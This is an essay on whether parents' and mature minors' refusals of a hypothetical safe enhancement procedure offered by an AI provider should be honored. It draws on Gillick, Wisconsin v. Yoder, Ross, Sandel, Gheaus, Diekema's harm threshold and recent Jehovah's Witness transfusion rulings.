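# Children, mature minors and parental refusals of enhancement

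## The cases in question and the terms needed to discuss them

An enhancement is an intervention that raises a healthy child's abilities or prospects above what they would otherwise be. Parents make nearly all decisions about a young child's body, adolescents gradually take over those decisions, and courts can overrule either to protect the child's welfare. Judges and doctors worked out these arrangements in cases about contraception, surgery, vaccines and blood transfusions. No legislature or court has settled how they apply to interventions that would only make a healthy child better at something.

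Suppose an AI system can carry out a safe procedure that produces a lasting improvement in memory after one session. The system offers it to two healthy children, a girl of 6 and a boy of 15. Anyone who refuses a real intervention can point to side effects or doubtful benefits, and those objections are often good enough to end the discussion. This invented example excludes both so that we can focus on whose refusal should count.

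Four disagreements can follow:

- The parents of the six-year-old refuse. She may have an opinion of her own, but few people would call it a decision.
- The fifteen-year-old wants the procedure and his parents refuse.
- The parents want it and the fifteen-year-old refuses.
- The fifteen-year-old and his parents all refuse, and only the provider thinks he would be better off with it.

Honoring a refusal means not providing the enhancement while the refusal stands, even when the provider judges that the child would benefit. The stakes depend on who in the family refuses. If the parents refuse an enhancement their child wants, honoring their refusal leaves the child without it. If the child refuses and the parents insist, going ahead means doing something to the body of a person who has said no. If the whole family refuses, a provider who goes ahead has nobody's permission and acts only on its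 own view of the child's good.

### Treatment and enhancement

Treatment restores health and normal functioning, while enhancement is meant to give a child more capacity than his or her inherent potential. *Ethical Issues in Medical and Surgical Enhancement* (Fleischman, 2016) distinguishes the two in roughly this way. Antibiotics for an ear infection are treatment, and the memory procedure is enhancement.

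Growth hormone for idiopathic short stature, one of Fleischman's examples, is harder to classify as treatment or enhancement. Doctors give this diagnosis when a child is very short and they can find no disease that explains it. Two ten-year-old boys might both be expected to reach an adult height of 160 centimetres, one because his pituitary gland makes too little growth hormone and the other because his parents are short. Even if the same injections would add the same few centimetres to each boy's height, they would count as treatment for the first boy and enhancement for the second.

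That result is defensible, because medicine needs a limit and disease provides one that doesn't change with fashion. But it's hard to believe that the boy with short parents loses less if his parents refuse. The label depends on why a child is short, but what he loses through a refusal depends on how short he is and how much it matters to him. The same problem could arise in the memory example. If the six-year-old had a worse memory than 98 in 100 children her age, and no scan showed anything wrong, the procedure would start to look a lot like growth hormone.

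Calling something an enhancement doesn't by itself show that parents may refuse it. Fleischman writes about parents who request enhancements and what doctors then owe them. In the cases discussed here, the provider offers the enhancement and the family declines it.

### Consent, refusal and who holds the power

Consent is permission that makes it lawful to do something to a person's body. Lord Fraser pointed out in the House of Lords' *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985), the leading English decision on children and medical consent, that even a doctor's physical examination of a girl would be an assault without valid consent from somebody. A refusal withholds that permission. Consent allows a doctor to act without obliging anyone, whereas a binding refusal rules the act out. Where a parent and a child can each give valid consent, the consent of one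 may be enough to proceed despite the other's refusal, so a person can have the power to permit a procedure without the power to forbid it.

Assent is the agreement of a child who lacks the legal power to consent. A six-year-old who holds out her arm for an injection assents. If she pulls her arm away, the doctor has a reason to stop and explain, and perhaps to try again another day, but her parents' consent still makes the injection lawful.

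Parental authority is the power to make these decisions for a child. Lord Fraser held that it exists for the child's benefit, and only so far as parents need it to do their duty. He quoted the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who derived parents' power from their duty. On this view, a parent who refuses an enhancement is carrying out a duty to the child, and others may ask whether the parent is doing it well.

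*Parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country", is the power of a court or state to protect people who cannot protect themselves, including children. Courts using this power usually apply the best-interests standard, which requires the decision that is best for the child, all things considered. English judges have long treated the child's welfare as paramount when deciding about a child's upbringing. The standard sets a goal but does not specify who judges whether a choice meets it. Parents, a doctor and a court can all believe they are applying it and still disagree.

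### The Gillick case

In December 1980 the Department of Health and Social Security issued revised guidance on contraception for young people. The department wrote that a doctor should always try to persuade a girl under 16 to involve her parents, and that advising her without their consent would be most unusual. In exceptional cases, however, the doctor could decide to prescribe contraception without involving her parents.

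Victoria Gillick, who then had four daughters, objected. In March 1981 she wrote to her local health authority that she would "formally FORBID" its staff to give any of them contraceptive or abortion advice or treatment before they were 16 without her consent. The authority replied that treatment was a matter for the doctor's clinical judgment. In August 1982 she sued the authority and the department. A High Court judge rejected her claim, the Court of Appeal accepted it, and in October 1985 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against her by three to two. She was contesting the rule itself, and nobody had suggested that any of her daughters was seeking contraception without her knowledge.

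To win, Mrs Gillick had to show that parents hold an absolute veto. Lord Fraser, in the majority, found that very hard to accept, because it would mean that a fifteen-year-old couldn't validly agree to have a broken arm set. He also did not accept that parents keep complete control until a certain birthday and then lose all of it. He thought wise parents let go gradually, and he endorsed an earlier judge's description of parental right as dwindling from control at the start to little more than advice at the end.

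He still wrote that parents are the best judges of a child's welfare in the overwhelming majority of cases. A doctor could proceed without them only if satisfied on five points: that the girl understands the advice; that the doctor cannot persuade her to tell her parents or to let him tell them; that she is very likely to have sex with or without contraception; that her physical or mental health is likely to suffer if she gets no help; and that her best interests require the doctor to give it without her parents' consent.

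Lord Scarman agreed with him but wrote in broader terms. In his view, the parents' right to decide about treatment ends once the child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to understand fully what is proposed. This test, which lawyers now call Gillick competence, is demanding. A girl asking for contraception would have to understand what the pill does, the moral and family questions, including her relationship with her parents, and the emotional and physical risks of sex at her age. A fifteen-year-old who wanted the memory procedure would presumably need to understand not only that it would make revision easier, but also something of what it means to forget less for the rest of his life and how defying his parents would affect the household.

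The test applies to each decision separately. The MDU's *Gillick competence*, a guide from a British medical defence organisation, extends the principle beyond contraception to other medical treatment. A young person who can consent to something simple and nearly risk-free may lack the competence to consent to something complex and dangerous. Even Lord Templeman, who dissented in 1985, accepted a version of this. He thought an intelligent fifteen-year-old could agree to have her tonsils removed, but he doubted that any girl under 16 had the balanced judgment to decide about sex and contraception. He also objected that a doctor who acts without the parents knows only what the girl chooses to tell him. Lord Brandon, the other dissenter, would have ruled out contraception for girls under 16 whatever their parents thought, because he thought it encouraged a crime by the man.

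The majority in *Gillick* decided a question about consent, and no girl in the case had refused anything. The decision therefore bears most directly on the family in which the fifteen-year-old wants the procedure and his parents refuse, and hardly at all on the one in which he refuses. Lord Scarman's language is broad enough to suggest that a competent child's refusal should carry the same weight as consent, but under later English law a court can override a refusal by a minor of any age, as Hadden explains in *Deciding for Others*.

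Even when a teenager agrees, it is unclear whether the law on treatment extends to enhancement. A healthy boy who asks for a better memory would fail Lord Fraser's requirement that his health be likely to suffer without the procedure. Lord Scarman's test has no such requirement, so a boy who fully understood the procedure might pass. But Lord Scarman was writing about medical treatment, and neither judge had reason to consider a healthy patient.

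### What is possible in 2026

Parents can already buy polygenic embryo screening, which its sellers advertise as genetic optimization. A laboratory reads the DNA of embryos created by in vitro fertilization (IVF) and combines the small effects of many genetic variants into a score for each disease or trait. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. According to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), Orchid calculates only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics offers eye colour, baldness and left-handedness as well. Screening costs up to $50,000, not including IVF. The companies claim to have scored thousands of embryos and helped produce dozens of babies, possibly hundreds.

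Estimates of how much IQ parents can gain by screening embryos differ. In September 2026 Nucleus announced a model that, by its own figures, finds a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), citing the company's white paper, puts the expected gain over an average embryo at half that, about 7 points. The smaller figure is fairer because parents who skip the screening don't generally end up with the lowest-scoring embryo. A 2019 paper in *Cell* had put the gain from ten embryos at about 3 points. In the University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?*, researchers who assessed the scores as they would any medical screening test call the predictions extremely uncertain and expect gains of perhaps a few IQ points and 1 to 3 centimetres of height.

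Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* objects that genetically similar people also tend to share regions and social circumstances, so some of what a score measures isn't biological. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings, which is the right kind of check because siblings mostly grow up in the same circumstances. But these siblings were of European ancestry and had taken one reasoning test. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that the oldest known children born after such screening were only a little over five, so nobody has yet been able to compare an embryo's predicted IQ with the IQ of the adult it became.

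In September 2026, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can identify the smartest embryo. The company said it would appeal. The ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine goes further in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025). It advises clinics not to offer polygenic embryo screening even for disease, and says that selecting for height or intelligence falls outside reproductive medicine.

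Embryo screening is less relevant to parental refusal than its publicity suggests. Choosing an embryo determines which child will be born, but it doesn't make any particular child more able than they would otherwise have been. A couple who decline screening also refuse nothing on a child's behalf, because there is no child yet.

Few enhancements exist for children already born. Fleischman's examples include growth hormone and psychotropic drugs taken to improve performance. The most familiar of these drugs are the stimulants that doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and their effects wear off within hours. NPR describes embryo editing as still part of a futurist vision, and artificial wombs and lab-grown eggs are in early research. A safe procedure that permanently improves a healthy child's memory is hypothetical, as is an AI system that could provide one.

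### Where the comparison with medicine gives out

Because there has been so little enhancement, the precedents have to come from medicine, and the starkest involve blood transfusions. Courts have overridden parents' objections to transfusions because a child who needs one can die without it. Refusing the memory procedure, by contrast, leaves the child's memory as it was.

Arguments for overriding parents to rescue a child therefore apply poorly to enhancement. Lord Templeman accepted that in an emergency a doctor may treat a child against a parent's wishes if the treatment is vital to the child's survival or health, but the six-year-old is not in an emergency. Refusing a blood transfusion can kill a child before she is old enough to decide for herself, whereas refusing this procedure only delays her choice if it works as well at 18 as at 6.

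That reasoning takes her present condition as the baseline, the condition with which people compare a child's situation when they ask whether someone has harmed her. This is usually the natural choice, but it would sometimes mislead. If the procedure works only on a young brain, waiting until she can choose means she never gets it. Or if most of her classmates have had it and her teachers have quickened the pace to suit them, her prospects would be worse even though her memory was unchanged.

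## The view that parents' refusals should be honored

If the parents of the six-year-old refuse the memory procedure, she remains a healthy child. People who favor deference to parents think that nearly settles the matter. In their view, a provider may ask the parents for their reasons and try to change their minds, but should then honor the refusal, even if it is a mistake. Some arguments for this view apply to almost any decision by loving parents, while others defend a refusal only on the grounds that enhancing the child would itself be wrong.

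### What parents know and what families need

The girl's parents have watched her for six years. They may know that she goes over every quarrel at bedtime, and they may suspect that forgetting lets her sleep. A provider can know what the procedure does for most children and still miss this. *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship* (McConnell, 2010) quotes the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's observation that a good memory is often, but not always, a blessing.

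The parents of a six-year-old mostly know what she is like now, but the procedure would still be affecting her at sixty. Parents also have interests of their own. *'Best interests' in paediatric intensive care* reports that parents indicated they considered only their child's welfare, and it raises the possibility that they had failed to recognize their own interests. A defender of deference can reply that parents only need to be more reliable than whoever would decide in their place. They usually are more reliable than a stranger who has known the child for an hour. But if their authority rests on knowing the child better than others do, it lasts only as long as that remains true, and by 15 a child may know things about himself that his parents don't.

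There is a case for honoring parents' refusals even when the parents are wrong. Small children need to trust that their parents are looking after them, and Quist (2019), in *Pediatric Decision Making*, warns that even a simple challenge from care providers can damage that trust in an otherwise healthy family. Children may wonder why their parents fell short, or feel that they have to take their parents' side. If a provider carried out the memory procedure over the parents' objections, the girl would learn at six that her parents couldn't stop a stranger from altering her.

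Supervision would also have no natural end. Treatment for an ear infection ends when the ear heals, but a provider could always offer a healthy child another enhancement. If parents had to justify every refusal, they would never be finished, which gives some basis for the fear that an AI system would one day forbid people to raise unenhanced children.

The usual objection is that a child is not her parents' property, like a house they may decline to improve for any reason or none. Most defenders of parental authority agree. *How should we decide how to treat the child* quotes the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who hold, much as Lord Fraser did in *Gillick*, that parents' rights over a child extend only as far as the child benefits from them. They add that adults have an interest of their own in raising a child, but it is an interest in looking after her well. On this account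 parents resemble trustees, who need some discretion because the beneficiary is worse off if outsiders can reopen every decision. Parents can therefore be owed deference without owning the child, but their authority exists for her sake and ends where its use no longer serves her, so it can't support an absolute veto.

### Ross's constrained parental autonomy

Lainie Friedman Ross, an American pediatrician and philosopher, developed constrained parental autonomy, a theory of how much discretion parents should have. She begins with the family. According to John Mullen's (2000) review of her 1998 book, *Children, Families, and Health Care Decision Making*, she thinks that rules designed for strangers, such as principles of fair distribution in a market, work badly in an intimate group.

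She then drops the requirement that parents do what is best for each child. Quist reports her reasons from two 2019 articles. People disagree about what is best, and the best-interests standard doesn't allow for differences in values between and within families. The standard is also too demanding. Parents with three children and two jobs can't do what is best for each child every day, and nobody thinks they are bad parents for it.

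Ross replaces the best-interests standard with a requirement that parents meet each child's basic needs, which Mullen describes as rather minimal prerequisites for later autonomy. Ross adds a constraint from Immanuel Kant, who held that one must never treat a person merely as a means. Her version lets parents use a child partly as a means, provided that they also respect the child as a developing person. Within those limits, parents may be guided by the interests of the family, including interests that don't reduce to those of any one member. Their decisions need only be good enough, and outsiders should not consider intervening unless the parents fail to respect the child's basic needs and interests.

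Suppose the six-year-old has an older brother with a learning disability, and the memory procedure wouldn't work on him. Her parents refuse it for her because they don't want her to overtake him so completely that the two can no longer do anything together. Under the best-interests standard, her brother's feelings count only so far as they affect her, but Ross would let the parents consider them directly.

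In one of Ross's examples, a six-year-old named Ann can donate bone marrow that her brother needs. Ross would let the parents agree to it, because the donation serves the family on which Ann's own well-being depends. She also thinks parents may require a competent fourteen-year-old to donate marrow to a sibling, even if he understands what donating involves and refuses, partly because it is in his long-term interest and partly because parents may shape the person he is becoming. By the same reasoning, parents could probably insist on the memory procedure for a fifteen-year-old who refused it, so the theory protects parents' decisions from their child's objections as well as from an eager provider.

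Mullen distrusts the idea of a family interest above the interests of the members and brings up Nazism and Stalinism, which seems an excessive comparison for a bone marrow donation. *Family interests and medical decisions for children* puts the question more usefully by comparing a sports team, which has a history and common goals, with a queue at a bus stop, where each person wants only their own bus. Families look more like teams, but somebody has to say what the family wants, and in practice the parents do. Ross could give up the family interest and keep most of her theory, since parents may weigh the brother's interests and their own without appealing to anything above the individuals. Few people object, for example, when a family moves to another town for the mother's job, though the children would rather stay.

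Quist agrees with Ross about the parents' authority but objects that the adults talk about the child without talking with the child. This omission matters little for a baby but a great deal for the fifteen-year-old.

Ross's view has some support among specialists. *New Ethical Guidance on Pediatric Decision Making* reports that 17 experts with diverse views met for three days and agreed on six recommendations, which give parents wide but not unlimited discretion. Ross explained that parents should promote their child's health interests but "are not held to a single 'best' judgment."

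### Could an enhancement be a basic need?

Under Ross's theory, the parents' freedom to refuse the memory procedure depends on whether a better memory is a basic need. Roland Pierik and Marcel Verweij, who write about vaccination, list a child's basic interests, and *Best Interest, Basic Interest, and Parental Autonomy in Child Vaccination Choices* describes their list as plausible. It includes clean water and nutrition, protection against lethal and disabling diseases, some level of safety and some basic education. A better memory isn't on the list, and it isn't a basic need under Ross's own definition either. An ordinary memory can't be an obstacle to autonomy, because people with ordinary memories grow up to run their own lives.

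Resistance to disease is a better candidate. A procedure might give healthy children an exceptionally strong immune system. McConnell points out that this would be an enhancement if the word means going beyond the normal human range, but not if it means improving something other than protection from disease. For Ross the label would not matter. If a lethal infection were common and children had no other protection, a strong immune system would be a basic need, and parents who refused the procedure would be failing to meet that need.

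What counts as a basic need can also expand. The list's reviewer suspects that it depends on context and might be better described as what people agree on. Until 1933, for example, Wisconsin required no more than eight grades of schooling, and it later required attendance to age 16. If schools did speed up to suit children with improved memories, an ordinary memory might become a handicap like illiteracy. Each family that accepted the procedure would then reduce other families' freedom to refuse it, without meaning to. Parents can answer that schools should keep teaching children with ordinary memories, and as long as schools do, the procedure stays optional under Ross's theory.

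### *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

The Amish are a Christian community who live mainly by farming and keep apart from modern society. Three Amish fathers in Green County, Wisconsin, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, stopped sending their children to school after the eighth grade. Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were 15 and Vernon Yutzy was 14, but state law required attendance until 16. Before the trial, the families' lawyer suggested Pennsylvania's arrangement, in which Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week and otherwise worked at home. The state superintendent rejected it as not substantially equivalent to ordinary schooling. A county court convicted the fathers and fined them $5 each.

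The Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed the convictions, and the U.S. Supreme Court also sided with the families in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Chief Justice Burger wrote for six of the seven justices who took part. He accepted that a state may require schooling, but held that only interests of the highest order could outweigh a legitimate claim to religious freedom.

He then compared what the Amish stood to lose with what the state stood to gain. Experts had testified, without contradiction, that high school would expose Amish teenagers to competition and worldly success at the age when they were supposed to learn farm work and grow into the faith. One expert thought compulsory attendance would eventually destroy the community. The state would gain one or two more years of schooling for children who already had eight. Amish parents kept training their children after those eight years, and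 an education expert called their learning by doing ideal preparation for Amish life. The Amish of Green County had no known criminals, nobody on public assistance and nobody out of work.

Wisconsin replied that some children would leave the community and be unprepared. Burger called this highly speculative, and saw no reason why hard-working people with practical skills should become a burden on anyone. The state also invoked its power as *parens patriae* to give children a secondary education whatever their parents wished. Burger rejected that claim because nobody had shown any harm to the children's physical or mental health. He accepted, though, that even religious parents may lose if their decision will jeopardize a child's health or safety, or could place significant burdens on society.

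Justice White agreed with the result but found the case close. He wrote that some Amish children might want to be nuclear physicists or ballet dancers and would need formal training. The case would have been very different for him if the parents had refused all schooling.

Justice Douglas dissented in part because the Court had treated the dispute as one between parents and the state. He argued that exempting the parents would impose their idea of religious duty on their children, so a court should first ask any child mature enough to disagree. Frieda had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her out of school, so Douglas joined the judgment for her father. Nobody had asked Barbara or Vernon for their views, and he wanted new hearings for them. He wrote that a child who wished to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer would have to break with Amish tradition, and he cited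 estimates that 30 to 50 percent of members left in some places. Burger answered that the state had prosecuted parents, not children, and that the case did not involve a child who wanted to attend high school. The Court expressly left undecided what should happen if parents kept such a child out of school.

*Yoder* is the closest legal precedent for refusing an enhancement because the children were healthy. A court that orders a blood transfusion is trying to save a child's life. Wisconsin was trying to give three teenagers more knowledge and more choices than they would otherwise have had, and their parents refused. The Court never required the parents to prove that leaving school was best for the children. It also exempted them from a law that bound everyone else. A provider who honors a refusal doesn't have to go that far, because no law requires a child to have a better memory and the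 provider only has to withhold the enhancement.

The precedent is narrow. Burger stressed three centuries of Amish history and thought few other religious groups could make the same case. He also said a merely philosophical objection, like Henry Thoreau's rejection of the values of his day, would not qualify. Parents who have only a general interest in how their child grows up must still obey a reasonable schooling law. If a legislature made the memory procedure compulsory, secular parents who simply disliked the idea would get little help from *Yoder* and would have to rely on the other arguments for deference.

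The argument that a plural society must let communities pass on their way of life doesn't depend on American constitutional law. Mullen reports that Ross defends the Amish partly with this argument, on the ground that people don't agree on what is good. He answers that disagreement in 1840 about who counted as a full human being didn't entitle slave traders to wide moral latitude. A milder objection is that the Amish take on the heavy obligations of their church voluntarily, at adult baptism in late adolescence. The community's survival may be a reason for adults who have made that commitment, but a child of 14 hasn't yet made it.

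Burger's reply was that forcing two more years of school on her would also do much to decide her religious future. That's right, since she hasn't accepted the majority's reasons either, and there is no neutral place to raise her while she makes up her mind. But this only makes the community's claim equal to the state's. Her parents have a stronger claim because she lives with them and depends on them, which is a reason about her and not about the survival of the Amish. Burger's reply is also weaker for the memory procedure than for high school. Two years among classmates who prize competition could change what a girl wants. A better memory, on its own, would leave her in the same home with the same family, and she would remember more of the religious teaching she hears.

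### Accepting the child one has

The political philosopher Michael Sandel defends parents' refusals by arguing against enhancement itself. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) writes that seeing life as a gift means recognizing that our talents are not wholly our own doing, and that not everything in the world is open to whatever use we want to make of it. Parents learn this early, because they love a child whose qualities they didn't choose. Sandel calls this attitude "openness to the unbidden," a phrase he borrows from the theologian William F. May. He thinks parents who set out to design a child lose this openness, and that the relationship suffers even if they never become tyrants.

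May distinguishes accepting love, which affirms the child as she is, from transforming love, which seeks her well-being, and thinks that each corrects the excesses of the other. Sandel agrees that parents have a duty to promote their children's excellence, and he accepts curing disease because it lets a child's natural capacities flourish. He then has to explain why parents may pay for piano lessons and exam tutors but not for a safe enhancement procedure. He concedes that the two are similar in spirit, and concludes that there is something wrong with high-pressure parenting as well.

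Dov Fox, a legal scholar, holds a similar view of what parents owe their children. In the abstract of *Parental Attention Deficit Disorder* (Fox 2008), he argues that parents must both guide their children's lives and accept them as they are, and that radical intervention into healthy, normal traits fails to balance the two. He includes environmental as well as genetic interventions, so his argument applies more directly to a six-year-old than arguments about designing embryos do. But Fox does not favor deferring to parents in general. He wants to question the near-absolute control that American family law gives them over medical decisions, and his worry is about parents who choose enhancement.

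So Sandel and Fox give parents a good reason to refuse, which is different from a right to have the refusal honored. That reason is also weaker when the child is the one asking, because a fifteen-year-old who wants the procedure isn't carrying out his parents' design. Jensen (2018), in *Prenatal Parental Designing of Children and the Problem of Acceptance*, argues that parents must be open to the individual choices that determine who a child becomes, and opposes enhancing children before birth on that ground. With a boy of 15, the same openness might mean accepting that he is someone who wants a better memory. Sandel would still have doubts, since he thinks adults who enhance themselves are also grasping at mastery. Those doubts might persuade the boy not to have the procedure, but they don't show that his parents should decide for him.

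The main objection comes from McConnell, although his target is Habermas. If parents give a child an excellent memory and she later wishes they hadn't, critics of enhancement conclude that the parents chose wrongly. But if the parents do nothing and she later says that a better memory would have made her life much better, the same critics don't count this regret against the parents. McConnell calls that a bias toward the status quo.

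Sandel's view suggests a partial answer, that a parent who declines need not claim an ordinary memory is best for her daughter, only that specifying her daughter's memory isn't her job. He fears a world in which parents become responsible for failing to choose the right traits, and he saw a similar shift in sport, where athletes on some teams were already criticized for playing without stimulants. His argument is persuasive about embryos, where the parents would be deciding what sort of child to have, but less so about a six-year-old girl whose parents already choose her school, food and bedtime. Once somebody has offered the procedure, refusing it is another choice her parents make for her, and she may reasonably ask them about it as an adult.

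### Gheaus on parents' power

In *Parental enhancement and symmetry of power in the parent–child relationship* (2016), the political philosopher Anca Gheaus objects to many enhancements because of the power they give parents. She begins with the premise that children have the same moral status as adults. Their relationships with adults should therefore be relationships between equals, and any inequality of power needs a justification. Small children can't protect their own interests, which justifies giving parents some power over them. But parents are entitled only to the power they need to give children what they are owed as a matter of justice, or to instill traits that morality requires.

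Gheaus imagines a parent who chooses a very low-risk hormone treatment because she would like a tall child. The child will become a successful basketball player with the treatment, or an equally successful runner without it. The child gains nothing overall, so the parent has used her power merely to please herself. Gheaus also objects to parents who use their power to give a child more than a fair share of advantages, such as elite private schooling or a superior IQ.

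Her argument also concerns how freely people enter a relationship. In a society where families arrange all marriages, Eirian might learn a few facts about the possible spouses and be allowed to choose one, Alexis, who gets no choice. Even if they later treat each other as equals, their marriage began unequally. Neither parents nor children used to have any say over whom they got. Parents who enhance an embryo gain some say, and the child can never have the same say over them.

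McConnell had earlier argued against Habermas that inequality of this kind is ordinary and harmless. Parents decide where a child lives, and a child can never exchange roles with her parents, yet both can have the same basic rights. Gheaus can accept all of that. She objects only to inequality that parents could have avoided and that serves no need of the child's. But her argument depends on a view of what children are owed as a matter of justice, which she deliberately leaves open.

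Gheaus's conclusion supports refusing in a limited range of cases. She is writing about existing embryos, but her argument about fair shares also applies to a six-year-old. Her argument about choosing whom to raise doesn't, because the girl's parents already have her. If the girl is entitled, as a matter of justice, to no more than an ordinary memory, her parents would need some further justification for using their power to give her a better one, and refusing would be right, not just permissible. If she is entitled to the better memory, the objection no longer applies. Gheaus would then rather have the state decide than leave the matter to parents, which is close to the opposite of deference. She takes no position on what the law should allow.

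Gheaus's argument can also count against a parental refusal, because a veto is a use of power too. If parents refuse the procedure because they would dislike having a son cleverer than they are, they have put their own preference first, just as the parent who wanted a basketball player did. Gheaus holds that children have a weighty interest in making the choices that suit their stage of development. If the fifteen-year-old has thought about the procedure and wants it, his parents need a reason for refusing that concerns his good.

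## The view that parents may be overruled only to prevent serious harm

Everyone who defends deference to parents sets a limit on it. For Ross, the limit is reached when a child's basic needs are at stake, and for Chief Justice Burger, when the child's health or safety is in danger. In *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004), the American pediatrician Douglas Diekema says he thinks a state may overrule parents only when their refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious, preventable harm. Otherwise the refusal stands, even if it is a poor decision. Saunders (2020) reports that the paper is so influential that people now refer to a growing "harm consensus".

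On this view, the parents who refuse the memory procedure may be overruled only if someone can show that they are seriously harming their daughter. Such harm is usually easy to show when parents refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs, but whether refusing an enhancement seriously harms a healthy child depends on what we compare her with.

### Diekema's eight conditions

Lawyers and doctors usually say that a court may step in when parents act against a child's best interests. Like Ross, Diekema thinks this standard is too demanding if taken literally. Nobody expects a parent to give up driving out for coffee because the ride puts her child at a small risk, and the law doesn't require parents to provide a college education. Diekema finds that American courts generally overrule parents when a child's life is in danger and give them great discretion when it isn't, whatever standard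 the judges cite.

He takes his alternative from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that only the prevention of harm to others justifies using power over someone against his will. When parents decide for a child, the child is one of those others. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg added that the interference has to work, and that no equally effective means may come at a lower cost to other values. Diekema builds eight conditions on this. A state should not consider forcing treatment on a child over her parents' objections unless all of them hold:

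1. The refusal puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.
2. The harm is imminent, so somebody has to act now.
3. The refused treatment is necessary to prevent the harm.
4. The treatment has proven efficacy.
5. The treatment doesn't itself put the child at significant risk of serious harm, and its benefits outweigh its burdens by clearly more than those of the parents' choice.
6. No other option would prevent the harm while intruding less on the parents.
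7. The state would do the same in all similar cases, whatever the parents' reasons.
8. Most parents would agree that the intervention was reasonable.

Diekema concedes that "significant" and "serious" are matters of judgment, but he replies that any standard needs interpreting, and that people should at least be arguing about harm rather than about which option is best. His examples narrow the range of harms that count as serious. They include death, pain and, from a list he borrows from Feinberg, the loss of physical health, emotional stability or "minimal intellectual acuity". If a child with cancer is suffering intensely because his parents refuse pain medication for fear that it will kill him, Diekema would have the state step in once gentler methods such as hypnosis had failed.

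A young child who will probably die, perhaps within hours, because her parents refuse a blood transfusion meets the conditions with little dispute. Transfusion is a proven treatment, it carries little risk, and it could save her life. Whether she needs it depends on what else would work, so doctors who have time should first look for a bloodless treatment or talk with the family's church elders. A judge would order the transfusion for any child in her position, including one whose parents feared contaminated blood and had no religious objection, and most parents would approve.

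Colin Newmark, a young boy in Delaware, had Burkitt's lymphoma, a fast-growing cancer. His parents were Christian Scientists, whose church relies on prayer for healing, and they refused chemotherapy that offered him less than a 40 percent chance of survival. Child protection officials wanted to authorize it anyway. In 1991 the Delaware Supreme Court sided with the parents because the treatment was so toxic and so likely to fail. By Diekema's arithmetic, the refusal raised Colin's chance of dying from 60 percent to 100 percent, so it exposed him to serious harm. But the court thought that the treatment failed the test of net benefit. Diekema allows that one could disagree with the calculation, and a 40 percent chance of survival is a lot to give up. Still, the case shows that even a fatal refusal can stand if the treatment is toxic enough and unlikely enough to work.

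Lynn Gillam, an Australian clinical ethicist, calls the decisions that the threshold leaves to parents the "zone of parental discretion". These decisions are worse for the child than the best available option but would probably not do significant harm. Suppose parents treat their daughter's eczema with a weak ointment because they dislike steroid creams. She itches for longer than she needs to, but the decision is inside the zone, so her doctor should advise them and then go along with it. If her skin became badly infected and they still refused effective treatment, their decision would fall outside the zone. Diekema wrote mainly about when to call in the state, while Gillam wrote for doctors deciding how hard to press parents. They draw the boundary in much the same place, and in *Limits on Parental Discretion in Medical Decision-Making* (2024), Diekema and several colleagues argue that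 the different principles for intervening converge.

### Jehovah's Witness parents in court

Jehovah's Witnesses, a Christian movement, refuse blood because of a biblical command to "abstain from blood". The American precedent that judges use against Witness parents comes from a child labor case, which Bioethics Today's *The End of an Absolute* (2026) recounts. Sarah Prince, a Witness in Massachusetts, was the guardian of her nine-year-old niece, who joined her in handing out the movement's literature. A court convicted Prince under the state's child labor laws, and she argued that the conviction violated her religious freedom and her rights as a guardian.

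The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944). Justice Rutledge wrote that religious freedom doesn't include a liberty to expose a child to ill health or death. "Parents may be free to become martyrs themselves," he added, but they may not make martyrs of children who are too young to choose for themselves.

The Witnesses had no rule against blood at the time. Woolley (2005), in *Children of Jehovah's Witnesses and adolescent Jehovah's Witnesses*, dates the ban to 1945 and the first American case about a child to 1951. Judges then applied Rutledge's remark to transfusions. According to *What to Do When You Can't Transfuse*, a 2026 clinical review, American courts have consistently held since *Prince* that parents cannot withhold lifesaving treatment on religious grounds. Woolley, who also examined cases from Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, found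 that courts ruled consistently on young children but not on adolescents who refuse blood themselves.

On its facts, though, *Prince* gives the state more power than Diekema would. The Court upheld the conviction even though a girl handing out literature beside her aunt is not at significant risk of serious harm. It also listed compulsory schooling among the ordinary ways a state may restrict parents. A legislature that made an enhancement compulsory could therefore cite *Prince*, just as parents who refused it could cite *Yoder*. The transfusion cases support much less state power, because the children in them were in medical danger.

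The Irish High Court ruled on the case of one of these children in a judgment published in June 2026. The eight-month-old had sickle cell disease, an inherited disorder of the red blood cells. The baby's level of hemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, was 5.6 grams per decilitre, below the doctors' transfusion threshold of 6. The mother objected on religious grounds. The Irish Times' *Baby given blood transfusion despite mother's objections on religious grounds* (2026) reports that the court was told her views deserved the "utmost respect" but should not prevent lifesaving treatment. The court allowed the transfusion, and the judge later noted that the baby was recovering well.

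Two months later a Scottish judge, Lord Braid, explained his decisions about three other children in the *Opinion of Lord Braid in the Petitions of Greater Glasgow Health Board* (2026). Two were boys from Witness families. Child A, aged 13, had an aggressive brain cancer and severe autism, and lacked the capacity to decide for himself. He would probably die without radiotherapy and chemotherapy, which were likely to make him anemic. His parents wavered about these treatments but firmly refused blood. Child B, aged 3, had sickle cell disease and needed kidney surgery. His doctors had used drugs to raise his hemoglobin since March, and they thought he was very unlikely to need blood during the operation.

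Braid authorized blood for both boys as a last resort, because either might need it before anyone could go back to court. Neither set of parents opposed the orders. Braid saw at least a hint that the parents expected the court to consent in their place so that their child would not die.

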